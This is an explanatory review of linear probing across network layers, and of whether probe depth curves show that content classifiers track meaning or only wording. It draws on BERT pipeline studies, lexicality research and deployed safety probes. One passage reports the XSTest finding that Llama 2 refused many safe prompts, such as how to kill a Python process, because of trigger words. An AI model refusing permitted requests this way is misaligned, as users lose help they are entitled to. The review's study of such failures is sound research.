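# Layer-by-layer probing as evidence of surface or semantic processing in content classifiers

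## What is a probe depth profile, and what is it supposed to show?

A probe depth profile is a curve that shows how well a simple classifier can predict some property of an input from a neural network's internal activity at each layer. Researchers have used these curves for about ten years to find out what information a network holds at each stage of its computation. Content moderation has a more ambitious use for them. Social media platforms and AI companies run content classifiers, models that label a text as allowed or not, and the people responsible for these models want to know whether they respond to what a text means or only to its words. Testing a classifier on examples answers this only for those examples, while a depth profile appears to offer a more general answer. The reasoning is that the network must have processed the meaning first if the harmful label becomes readable only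 in deep layers, whereas a label that is readable from the start could be predicted from the wording alone.

### Layers, hidden states and probes

Most current text classifiers are transformers, the type of network that also underlies large language models. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table. These vectors form the input embedding, or layer 0. Each later layer updates every token's vector in two ways: an attention step adds information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step adds the result of a calculation on that token's vector alone. The vector that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the update as a sum, which in simplified form is

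hidden state at layer *l* = hidden state at layer *l* − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output.

Because each layer adds to the vector, its length stays the same from the first layer to the last.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property, such as toxicity, from a network's hidden states at one layer while the network itself stays fixed. Researchers use probes because they can't tell whether hidden states carry information about a property by looking at the raw numbers. If a linear probe does well on texts that were not in its training data, the hidden states at that layer carry information about the property in a form that a linear classifier can use.

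### The recipe

*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) applies the usual procedure to moderation data and is a convenient worked example.

1. Choose a property and collect labelled texts. They took 200 posts about self-harm from X-Sensitive, a collection of English social media posts, and 200 control posts that fell into none of its six sensitive categories.
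2. Freeze the network. The texts pass through it, but its weights no longer change. One of their four networks was Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 28 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers.
3. Collect one vector per text per layer. They used the hidden state of the last token.
4. Fit one logistic regression per layer. For a vector **x** it computes the probability of the self-harm label as σ(**w** · **x** + *b*), where the weights **w** and the constant *b* are what the probe learns and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
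5. Score each probe on held-out items. They split the posts into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth and rotated, so that every post served once as a test item.
6. Plot the mean score against the layer number.

For Qwen3-0.6B, that gives 28 points on the curve and 140 fitted probes. Each probe has 1,024 weights but only 320 training posts. A linear classifier with more weights than examples can usually fit its training labels perfectly, whatever they are, so only the held-out score is worth plotting. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros penalised large weights, a standard guard against overfitting.

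Step 3 involves a choice between using the last token's hidden state and averaging the hidden states of all tokens, which is called mean pooling. In the language models that most of these studies use, attention runs only backwards, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole text. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used mean pooling over the tokens of a model's generated replies, at each of 34 layers. Its labels came from another toxicity classifier, so the probes learned to predict that classifier's output rather than human judgments. The choice of method matters most at the left end of the curve. At layer 0, a mean-pooled vector averages over all the words in the text, while the last token's vector may represent only a question mark. Some studies leave out layer 0 and start after the first layer. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector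 for your experiment*, includes it, and so gets 27 points from a model with 26 layers.

Studies also differ in the measure they plot on the vertical axis. Accuracy is the share of test items that a probe labels correctly, and it misleads when one class is rare. If 50 posts in 1,000 are toxic, a classifier that calls every post harmless has an accuracy of 0.95. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged posts that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic posts that the classifier flags). The classifier that calls every post harmless has an F1 of 0 on the toxic class and a macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, of about 0.49. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports macro-F1 for this reason. It also uses the profile to build a harm detector, which combines all layers of a language model and gives each layer a weight according to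 the F1 of its probe, from 0 for the worst layer to 1 for the best.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros chose AUROC because it does not depend on a threshold between "flag" and "allow". A good AUROC therefore does not show whether any particular threshold would work in deployment.

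Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros found that AUROC rose with depth. On X-Sensitive, all four networks scored best at the last layer, with AUROC ranging from 0.703 for Qwen3-0.6B to 0.817 for Gemma-3-4B. On a second self-harm dataset, with 600 posts, the same networks' best scores ranged from 0.923 to 0.972, at the last layer or the one before it. They attribute the higher scores on the second dataset to its cleaner labels and to the greater amount of figurative language in X-Sensitive.

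### Where the method comes from

Alain and Bengio (2016) named the layer-by-layer method and gave it its standard form in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the wider idea to 2015 studies of word embeddings. Alain and Bengio worked on images and compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once without disturbing it.

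Alain and Bengio probed three image classifiers. In the smallest, which recognises handwritten digits, the random layers already reduced probe error from 8% to 2% before training. After training, error fell at nearly every step through the network. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, probe error was 99% at the raw image, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the sixteenth and last, with one tiny reversal along the way. Error also fell smoothly with depth in the third network, Inception v3. Alain and Bengio's main finding was that the classes become more linearly separable with depth, almost without exception. They found this surprising because training puts direct pressure only on the last layer to separate the classes.

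Part of the fall in error along the ResNet-50 curve may come from later probes having larger inputs. Each block's output was reduced to one number per channel, and the early blocks have 256 channels while the last ones have 2,048. Input size can't explain the whole fall, because error still dropped from 0.77 to 0.51 across the six consecutive blocks that all have 1,024 channels. Transformer profiles avoid this problem because hidden states have the same length at every layer.

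Alain and Bengio attribute the rise in probe scores with depth to a better format for the information, not a larger amount of it. A later layer cannot contain more information about the input than an earlier one, because the network computes the later layer from the earlier one alone (this is the data processing inequality). They compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the same file. Both contain the same information, but a person can easily recognize the lion only in the photograph. A low probe score at an early layer therefore means that a linear classifier could not extract the information, which may still be present.

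Probing was originally intended partly as a diagnostic tool. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately bad 128-layer network with a shortcut connection around the first half. Training appeared to succeed, but probes showed that the bypassed half was doing nothing useful. The probes in these experiments predicted the same classes the networks had learned to predict, and those classes became easier to read in deeper layers. The experiments did not contrast surface features with meaning. Researchers began to treat this kind of result as evidence that deeper layers process meaning in later work on language.

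### Two meanings of "shallow"

The word "shallow" can describe a position in a network or a kind of response, which makes it easy to miss the step from one to the other. *NeuroBreak* (2025), a study of how jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) work inside language models, uses "shallow layers" to mean layers near the input. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that probes capture "shallow patterns", meaning cues in wording and format. A response to such cues could in principle occur at any layer.

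The question "How do I kill a Python process?" asks how to stop a running computer program. A filter that objects to it because of the word "kill" is shallow in the sense that it responds only to wording. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts of this type and 200 unsafe counterparts that differ by a small edit, such as "kill a person" instead of "kill a Python process". Among the chat models tested, Llama 2 with its original system prompt refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to what they call lexical overfitting, in which a word like "killing" triggers refusal regardless of the rest of the sentence.

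Their evidence consists entirely of outputs, so it shows wording-only behaviour but not where in the network it arises. The rule could depend on the first layer or the last. An early layer can also use context, because after one attention step the hidden state for "process" can already include information from "kill" and "Python". Whether wording-only responses are associated with early layers in practice has to be tested.

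### Three objects behind one score

Suppose the Python question goes to a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The guard's decision is the label it outputs, which determines what happens to the user. A researcher can also train a probe on the guard's hidden states. The probe is a separate classifier with its own training labels, and its answer may differ from the guard's. A developer can also drop the guard's output label and use a probe to filter instead.

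In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) studied AI agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools. They built pairs of recorded interactions in which every message and the final action are identical, and only the description of the called tool differs, making one member of each pair unsafe. Three guard models gave the unsafe member a higher output score no more often than chance. Yet a single direction estimated from the guards' hidden states ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly, and it worked best in the middle layers. A depth profile of these guards would therefore show high accuracy even though their output scores did not distinguish the safe member from the unsafe one.

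Jiao and Anderson then used the probe itself as the guard. Their linear probe, trained on the hidden states of an ordinary language model, reached a mean macro-F1 of 80.7 on six benchmarks, against 62.3 for the best existing guard. Much of the lead came from training on data from the same benchmarks. When they held each benchmark out of training, the lead shrank to 1.5 points (62.6 against 61.1).

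Probes of this last kind are already in commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind probes that read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When the score exceeds a threshold, the system can intervene before the model continues answering. The probes add little computation because the model computes its hidden states anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses linear probes in a similar way to detect harmful output while a model is still generating it. Because these probes serve as the deployed filter, finding that one relies on trigger words would reveal a fault in the filter itself, whereas the same finding about a researcher's probe on a guard model would not show whether the guard relies on them too.

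### The inference and its premises

*NeuroBreak* illustrates the usual reasoning. Its probes for harmful prompts, fitted on 3,600 examples and checked on 400, ranged in accuracy from 76% in the early layers to 93% in later ones. The paper concludes that early layers capture "limited semantic information". The curve shows that probes could predict the harmful label more accurately in later layers, by up to 17 percentage points. It does not show what information produced the gain, or whether the initial 76% came from words or from meaning. Inferring how a content classifier works from such a curve requires four premises, which the following sections test in turn.

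1. **Wording is readable early and meaning only later.** *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), which tracks harmful intent across layers, builds this into its theory: early layers process surface form, later layers increasingly abstract properties, and harmful intent belongs with the latter. It relies on earlier probing studies of the order in which linguistic information appears. If meaning can be readable early too, an early rise is no sign of a superficial classifier.

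2. **The score reflects the network and not the probe or the dataset.** In Belinkov's notation, probe performance is PERF(*g*, *f*, D_O, D_P). It depends on the probe *g*, the network *f*, the data that trained the network and the data that trained and tested the probe. A depth profile holds these fixed and varies only the layer, which helps when comparing one layer with another. It does not help if every harmful example in the probing data shares some give-away phrase, and for that researchers need controls.

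3. **The classifier uses what the probe reads.** The network and the probe learn separately, and the network's output plays no part in the probe's score. Belinkov regards this disconnect as a main limitation of the method: a property can be present in hidden states without affecting the prediction.

4. **A given depth means the same thing in different networks.** Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros compare networks of 16, 28 and 34 layers by relative depth, the layer number divided by the total. An auditor who wants to rank filters with different architectures by their profiles has to assume that halfway through one network corresponds to halfway through another. Belinkov points to a further difficulty. Networks usually differ in their training data as well as their design, so a difference between two profiles says something about two trained models and not yet about two architectures.

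## Do networks process wording first and meaning later?

The idea that early layers handle wording and later layers handle meaning comes mainly from two 2019 studies of BERT, a transformer that Google trained to guess hidden words from the context on both sides. Both studies found an order in which linguistic properties emerge across the layers, and the usual interpretation of layer-by-layer probing results for content classifiers depends on that order. The order holds on average over many examples, but later work has found that it changes with the method and that wording still affects hidden states deep in the network.

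### Ten properties at twelve layers

In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) trained probes on all 12 layers of BERT-base. The probes' input was the hidden state of a marker token that BERT places before every text. The ten tasks came from an existing collection that classifies them as surface, syntactic or semantic. The table gives probe accuracy in per cent.

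| Task | Category | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Which words occur | surface | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | syntactic | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| Sequence of main constituents | syntactic | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| Disturbed word order | syntactic | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
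| Tense | semantic | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | semantic | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
| Number of the object | semantic | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
| Randomly replaced noun or verb | semantic | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |
| Swapped clauses | semantic | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |

Jawahar and colleagues conclude that BERT's lower layers encode surface information, its middle layers syntax and its top layers meaning. The average best layer is 3.5 for the surface tasks, 7.3 for the syntactic ones and 8.6 for the semantic ones. The surface tasks clearly peak earlier than the rest, but the syntactic and semantic averages are only 1.3 layers apart, and the two ranges overlap. Probes detect the number of the subject, a semantic task, best at layer 6 and disturbed word order, a syntactic task, best at layer 9, which is the reverse of the predicted order.

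The "semantic" label also covers two different kinds of task. Tense and number are usually visible in the form of one word, such as "walked" or "dogs", and probes for them already score between 77% and 82% at layer 1. Detecting a replaced word or swapped clauses requires information about how several words fit together, and probes for these tasks start near 50%, the score expected from guessing. The same is true of disturbed word order, which counts as syntax. Whether a task starts well or at chance seems to depend on how many words must be combined, which only partly matches the distinction between wording and meaning.

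A second experiment in the same study supports the same conclusion. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys" although the singular "cabinet" comes between them. Jawahar and colleagues trained probes to predict the verb's number and sorted the test sentences by how many such distracting nouns they contained. With none, the score was 91 at layer 1. With one, it was 40 at layer 1 and rose to 76 at layer 8. The probes predict the same property in both groups, so the depth at which they can read it depends on how hard the sentences are.

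Surface information fades with depth but does not disappear. At the last layer, probes predicted sentence length with 69.5% accuracy, against 90.9% in a copy of BERT with random weights, so training itself made length harder to read. When probes had to tell which words occur, they scored 49.1% at the last layer of the trained network and 0.1% at the last layer of the untrained copy. The trained network's low score at layer 1 on this task (24.9%) is probably because the probes used the marker token's vector, which starts out identical for every text and picks up information about the words only through attention.

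### Two ways to locate a property

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked whether BERT's layers follow the same order as older language software, which worked from word classes through grammar to meaning. They used eight labelling tasks, including part-of-speech tagging, grammatical dependencies, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (whether "he" and "the man" are the same person). Each probe could read only the vectors of the words to be labelled, so any information it had about the rest of the sentence came from BERT.

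They did not simply compare one probe per layer, because information about a phrase may be spread over several layers. Their first method, scalar mixing, gives the probe a weighted sum of all layers:

mixed vector = γ · Σ *s*(*l*) · hidden state at layer *l*

The weights *s*(*l*) are positive and add up to 1, γ is a scaling factor, and the probe learns both along with its own parameters. A layer with a high weight was useful for the task. To sum up the weights in one number, Tenney and colleagues multiply each layer number by its weight and add the results:

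centre of gravity = Σ *l* · *s*(*l*)

The second method, cumulative scoring, trains a series of probes. The first sees only layer 0, the next sees layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the whole network. The gain Δ(*l*) is the improvement in F1 when layer *l* joins the mix. The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

expected layer = Σ *l* · Δ(*l*) / Σ Δ(*l*), with both sums starting at layer 1

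Later authors sometimes use "expected layer" for the centre of gravity as well. An invented network with four layers shows how the two differ.

| Layer | Mixing weight | F1 with all layers so far | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.60 | |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The centre of gravity is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.7. The expected layer is (1 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.08 + 3 × 0.02) / 0.30 = 1.4. The expected layer leaves out what the probe could already label at layer 0, which is most of the task in this example. Both are averages, so they don't show the shape of the distribution. For example, equal weights on all five layers give a centre of gravity of 2, and so does a weight of 1 on layer 2 alone.

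In the 24-layer BERT-large, the tasks came in the same order on both statistics: parts of speech first, then constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order was broadly the same in the 12-layer BERT-base. The weights for syntactic tasks were concentrated on a few layers, while those for two of the more semantic tasks, relations between entities and detailed properties of semantic roles, were close to uniform. Near-uniform weights put the centre of gravity near the middle of the network whether or not the middle layers play a special role in the task.

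The two statistics also highlighted different layers. For many tasks, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to probes guessing many labels from shallow statistical patterns, with only the harder examples requiring the later layers. Even at layer 0, probes tagged 89% of words with the correct part of speech.

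They also followed individual sentences through BERT-base and found cases that broke the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled "toronto" a place. Probes on later layers identified its semantic role as the thing being "smoked", and then the entity label changed to an organisation, the sports team. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", early probes labelled "today" a common noun and a date. Later probes labelled "china today" as the name of a broadcaster, and then its semantic role changed. In the first sentence, the semantic role, supposedly a later stage, was identified before the correct entity label, supposedly an earlier one. A content classifier may likewise process a single post in an order that differs from the average, and an averaged curve would not show this.

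### Other methods give other orders

The pipeline is less tidy within a single task. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, probed a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one and found roughly the same pipeline in both, although the weights peaked at different layers. They then compared word classes within the part-of-speech task. For 85% of the test words, all 26 single-layer probes were correct, so they analysed the remaining 1,720 words. Scores for closed word classes, such as pronouns and determiners, rose for about six layers and then stayed level. Scores for verbs kept improving over more layers than those for nouns, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers. The single peak for "part of speech" is therefore an average over word classes with quite different profiles.

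Changing the probe raised a more serious challenge. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) studied GPT-2, a 12-layer language model in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, on five of the tasks that Tenney and colleagues had used. With a conventional probe that used scalar mixing, the order was much the same as theirs: parts of speech, constituents, semantic roles, entities, coreference.

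Their alternative uses the network itself as the probe. The input is the sentence followed by the phrase to be labelled, and the answer is the label symbol to which GPT-2 gives the highest probability of coming next. Training leaves the network's weights fixed. It adjusts only a prefix, a series of vectors placed in front of the input, and selects which attention heads to keep. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up an attention step, and the method kept 96 of GPT-2's 144. The share of heads kept in each layer then replaces the mixing weight in the centre of gravity. This produced the order semantic roles, coreference, constituents, entities, parts of speech, with the most elementary property last.

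The evidence doesn't settle which order is right. One advantage of prompting is that it learned little by itself. On a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, it tagged 13.1% of words correctly, hardly better than always giving the most common tag (12.6%). The conventional probe reached 47.9% on the same copy, so it must have learned part of the task from its training labels. But prompting did worse on another standard check, in which every word gets an arbitrary tag. A good probe should do much better on the real tags than on the arbitrary ones, and the difference was 19.8 points for prompting and 24.4 for the conventional probe. Li and colleagues dispute the value of that check, because all methods' scores on the arbitrary tags also dropped when the weights were random.

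The two orders also measure different things. A mixing weight reflects how useful a layer's hidden states are to an outside classifier, while the surviving heads are those the network needs to produce its own answer. Because the method keeps 96 of 144 heads, the centre of gravity can only range from 4.5, if every head in the top four layers is removed, to 8.5, if every head in the bottom four is removed. Small differences in which heads survive can therefore reorder the tasks. Li and colleagues advise against claims about order that rest on one method.

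Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the probes of both 2019 studies and concluded that the pipeline-like separation "lacks conclusive empirical support". They object to layer depth as the explanation, but do not deny that BERT's structure reflects linguistic categories. Using GridLoc, a new probe that also takes into account token position, training round and random seed, they found stronger regularities than those tied to layers.

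### Wording persists at every depth

These disputes concern the order in which linguistic properties appear. For content classifiers it matters just as much whether wording loses its influence once meaning has become readable. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this directly with sets of three texts: an anchor, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shares most of the anchor's words but means something else. One of their examples is:

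- anchor: "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building."
- paraphrase: "The building contains the parked motorcycle."
- distractor: "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building."

For each layer, they turned every text into one vector, by mean pooling the token vectors or taking the last one, and measured the distances between the texts' vectors. A layer gets a triplet right if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If the order of the three distances were random, a layer would get a third of the triplets right. A layer that responds mainly to shared words would do worse.

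They ran 125,000 such comparisons on CounterFact, a set of factual prompts in which the distractor usually names a different person or place. They also used 4,752 items from SugarCrepe++, a set of image captions that includes the motorcycle example. They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each before and after instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests), and two embedding models, which developers train specifically to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors.

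Distractors caused errors in the ordinary language models at all depths. The errors became less frequent in the later layers, but on SugarCrepe++ they were still common in the last layer. Instruction tuning made little difference in the first half of the network and helped in the second half. The embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact, where a changed name identifies the distractor. On SugarCrepe++ they performed well when the main object changed, but poorly when only an attribute or a relation did, as with "inside" and "outside".

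Rizwan and colleagues also trained token-identity probes, which use a token's hidden state to predict the original input token. Each probe applies a linear transformation to the hidden state and picks the vocabulary entry whose input embedding points in the most similar direction. The probes did very well in the earliest layers, as expected from premise 1. Their accuracy then fell to its lowest point around the middle of the network, partly recovered, and dropped again near the output.

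The layers where tokens were hardest to identify were among the worst at telling paraphrases from distractors, whereas a simple shift from wording to meaning should make them good at it. Between 40% and 60% relative depth, token identity was hard to read and shared wording caused the most errors in the distance test. Performance also dipped there on classification, retrieval and sentence-similarity tasks from MTEB, a large benchmark for text vectors, but not on clustering or reranking (sorting search results). One of the three classification datasets consists of toxic online comments, so the dip may well affect toxicity profiles too, though the published curve averages over all three datasets.

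Probes for word senses, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or a company, also became less accurate at mid-depth. Their accuracy recovered only partly in the later layers, which did no better than the early ones, even though word sense is a matter of meaning by any ordinary standard.

The distance test is limited because it compares whole vectors, while a trained probe can use the few directions that matter and ignore the rest. A layer may therefore fail on the motorcycle triplet even though a linear probe could separate "inside" from "outside" there. The test does show that shared wording accounts for much of the similarity between hidden states, even late in the network. If certain words are associated with the harmful label in a probe's training data, the probe could pick up those words at a late layer as well as at an early one.

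Wording also affects tools that use late layers. BERTScore, a common measure of summary quality, compares texts using a language model's hidden states, in this case from layer 40. Rizwan and colleagues had another language model write texts that reused the words of a news article but did not cover its subject. These texts scored at least as high as the real summary for 64% of 500 articles.

### Are the middle layers the best or the worst?

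The dip at mid-depth conflicts with an influential result from the year before. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) evaluated every layer of several networks on 32 MTEB tasks and found that some intermediate layer outperformed the last one in nearly every task. The average advantage was between 2 and 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

Their explanation uses a measure called prompt entropy, which describes how widely the token vectors of one text spread out:

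entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the *i*-th of their main directions. If all tokens have the same vector, the entropy is 0. If eight tokens have equally long vectors at right angles, it is log 8, or about 2.1. In Pythia, a language model with backward-only attention, entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues interpret this drop as compression, in which the network discards noise and keeps what matters for the meaning.

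Rizwan and colleagues found the same drop in entropy, but in their results the best layers came after it, usually among the last few though not always the very last. Hidden states represented meaning poorly where compression was strongest. Performance also dipped in one of the embedding models, which uses attention in both directions and whose entropy stays roughly constant, so compression alone can't be the cause.

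The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Skean and colleagues averaged over classification, clustering and reranking, and the last two are task types where Rizwan and colleagues saw no dip. The studies also used different networks. No one has yet run both analyses on the same networks and tasks, so it is too early to call the middle layers either the best or the worst place to look for meaning. Both studies found that meaning does not become steadily easier to read up to the last layer. A bump or dip in the middle of a toxicity profile could therefore come from the underlying language model and have nothing to do with toxicity.

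Skean and colleagues also compared five vision transformers. In four of them, probe accuracy rose all the way to the last layers. In the fifth, AIM, it peaked in the middle layers. AIM learns to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next word. The researchers conclude that the training objective affects how probe accuracy changes across layers more than the kind of data does.

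### Low-level features can also peak late

An experiment on images gives a counterexample to the mirror image of Premise 1, which is that a low-level feature should be most readable near the input. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 image classifiers and probed them for two concepts, snakes and a transition from fine detail to a smooth area, such as the stitching of a baseball next to its plain surface. Probes detected the transition best at intermediate layers and less well at the earliest and latest ones, even though it involves no knowledge of objects. Accuracy for snakes rose steadily with depth, probably because snake species were among the classes the network had learned to recognise.

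The evidence is thin in places. The test set for the frequency concept had only 20 images, so one image changes the accuracy by 5 percentage points. Konz and colleagues also chose the example images by how strongly they activated certain neurons in a middle layer of another network, which may have biased the result towards middle layers. The result is still plausible, because a network must detect fine detail and smoothness before it can compare neighbouring areas to find such a transition, and this takes several layers. Some of their other evidence fits the traditional view. When they estimated which training images mattered most to the snake probes, those for an earlier layer tended to have snake-like textures and those for deeper layers tended to show whole snakes.

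### What is left of the premise

The evidence supports only a weaker form of Premise 1. The exact tokens are easiest to read in the earliest layers, and properties that depend on combining many words tend to become readable later. But a property can depend on combining words without being about meaning. Disturbed word order, for example, is a matter of form but becomes readable late. Word senses, which are a matter of meaning, can be as readable in early layers as in late ones.

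A content classifier's label can cover both easy and hard cases. For example, a post with a slur and a post that insults someone through irony can both count as toxic, but a probe may be able to identify the one with the slur many layers earlier. The layer at which the probe's overall accuracy rises then depends partly on how many posts of each kind the dataset contains. An early rise could come from a dataset full of easy cases, even if the classifier handles the hard ones well. A late rise does not rule out a classifier that relies on wording, because wording remains available in later layers.

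## How should the shape of an accuracy curve be read?

A probe's accuracy at a single layer is hard to interpret, so researchers look at how it changes from layer to layer. Leung shows why with two sets of probes on Gemma 3 1B, a small 26-layer language model. Both reach an accuracy of 1.000, but at different depths and for different reasons.

### One network, two curves

The first set of probes predicted plain sentiment. Each prompt was a fixed template with a positive or negative adjective, and none of the adjectives in the 48 test prompts occurred in the 144 training prompts. The probe at layer 0 labelled all 48 correctly. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 in almost every layer, with one or two prompts mislabelled in the deepest ones. Leung concludes that sentiment was readable here without any computation by the network, because the embeddings of the adjectives already separate the two classes.

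For the second set, the label depended on two words together. "Wonderful" counts as positive and "not wonderful" as negative, while "terrible" is negative and "not terrible" positive. A linear classifier that sees only which words occur gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights to a constant. Let *p* be the weight of "wonderful", *q* that of "terrible", *n* that of "not", and *b* the constant plus the rest of the template. A positive total means a positive label, so correct labels require four conditions:

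| Phrase | Label | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | positive | *b* + *p* > 0 |
| not terrible | positive | *b* + *q* + *n* > 0 |
| terrible | negative | *b* + *q* < 0 |
| not wonderful | negative | *b* + *p* + *n* < 0 |

Adding the first two conditions gives 2*b* + *p* + *q* + *n* > 0. Adding the last two gives 2*b* + *p* + *q* + *n* < 0. Both can't be true, so no choice of weights works. This pattern is called an exclusive-or, because the label is positive if either the adjective is negative or "not" is absent, but not both. The argument also applies to a linear probe on mean-pooled vectors at layer 0, where each word still makes a fixed contribution to the score.

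A linear function of the words can satisfy any three of the four conditions, so it could label 75% of a balanced test set correctly. Logistic regression does worse because every word occurs equally often with both labels, so the best fit gives every word a weight of zero. Consistent with this, Leung's word-count baseline scored at chance.

The probe scored 0.500 at layer 0, then 0.59, 0.64, 0.56, 0.73, 0.88, 0.97 and 0.98 at layers 1 to 7, and 1.000 from layer 8 onwards. With 64 test prompts, the standard error at chance is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 64), or about 6 points, so the scores at layers 1 to 3 are hard to tell from guessing. The 0.73 at layer 4 is well above chance but still within the 0.75 that a linear function of the words could reach. Layer 5 is the first to exceed that limit. Layers 6 and 8 differ by two prompts.

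This is one self-published experiment on one model. Prompts that share templates are not independent, so the true error is probably larger, but the overall contrast is still far too large to be chance. It shows that by layer 8 a linear probe can read the combined effect of two words in a fixed template. Leung notes that it does not show which parts of the network combine them.

### Flat from layer 0

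Researchers usually interpret a flat, high curve as Leung does for plain sentiment, concluding that the property is present in the wording and the network adds nothing. This conclusion is as much about the test items as about the network. The same network that separated "wonderful" from "terrible" at layer 0 also handled negation a few layers later, which a researcher with only the plain-sentiment dataset would not have discovered.

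Layer numbering can also mislead. In Jiang (2026), *Refit the Probe*, probes on small four-layer networks predict the nesting depth at each point in a sequence of brackets. The transformer's curve is at its ceiling from "layer 0", but Jiang uses that name for the output of the first transformer layer, after attention has run. Nesting depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so no single bracket reveals it. A curve that is flat from the first processed layer onwards can therefore reflect a calculation over many tokens within that layer, and some network designs themselves produce early plateaus.

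### A gradual rise

Researchers usually take a steady rise in accuracy across layers to mean that the network builds up an abstract property step by step. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) interpret their curves this way in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*. They probed four language models with 1,128 exam and student questions labelled by Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank tasks by the thinking they demand, from "Remember" to "Create". The six levels were equally common, so guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. Probe accuracy was well above that at the first layer and rose to about 90%.

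A classifier trained on word counts alone reached 73%, as might be expected, since "define" and "list" are typical of the lowest level and "design" of the highest. Raimondi and Gabbrielli probed the last token, which has to collect information about the other words through attention. The rise to 73% could therefore reflect information about individual words reaching the last token, without any abstract notion of difficulty. The remaining 17 points could come from word order and question format, which word counts ignore, rather than from meaning. Raimondi and Gabbrielli attribute a recurrent confusion between "Apply" and "Create" to the imperative phrasing that both share. A classifier trained on sentence embeddings, which are vectors designed to represent what a sentence means, scored only 62%, which suggests that phrasing matters more for these labels than subject matter.

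They also define an onset, the first layer where accuracy reaches 0.90. The onset is layer 2 in Qwen, layer 4 in both Llama and a DeepSeek model distilled from Llama, and layer 11 in Gemma. On a gradual curve, a slightly lower cut-off could move the onset by several layers.

### A peak in the middle

A peak or dip in accuracy at mid-depth can be a general feature of the underlying language model, as the disagreement between Skean's and Rizwan's groups shows. A rise followed by a fall therefore does not establish that the network computes the property in the middle layers and later discards it to prepare its output.

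A fall in accuracy may also mean that the probe has lost an easy cue. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) found that part-of-speech accuracy dropped slightly from one layer to the next, while the probe's reliance on recognising individual words dropped much more. The later layer may therefore represent parts of speech better despite its lower score.

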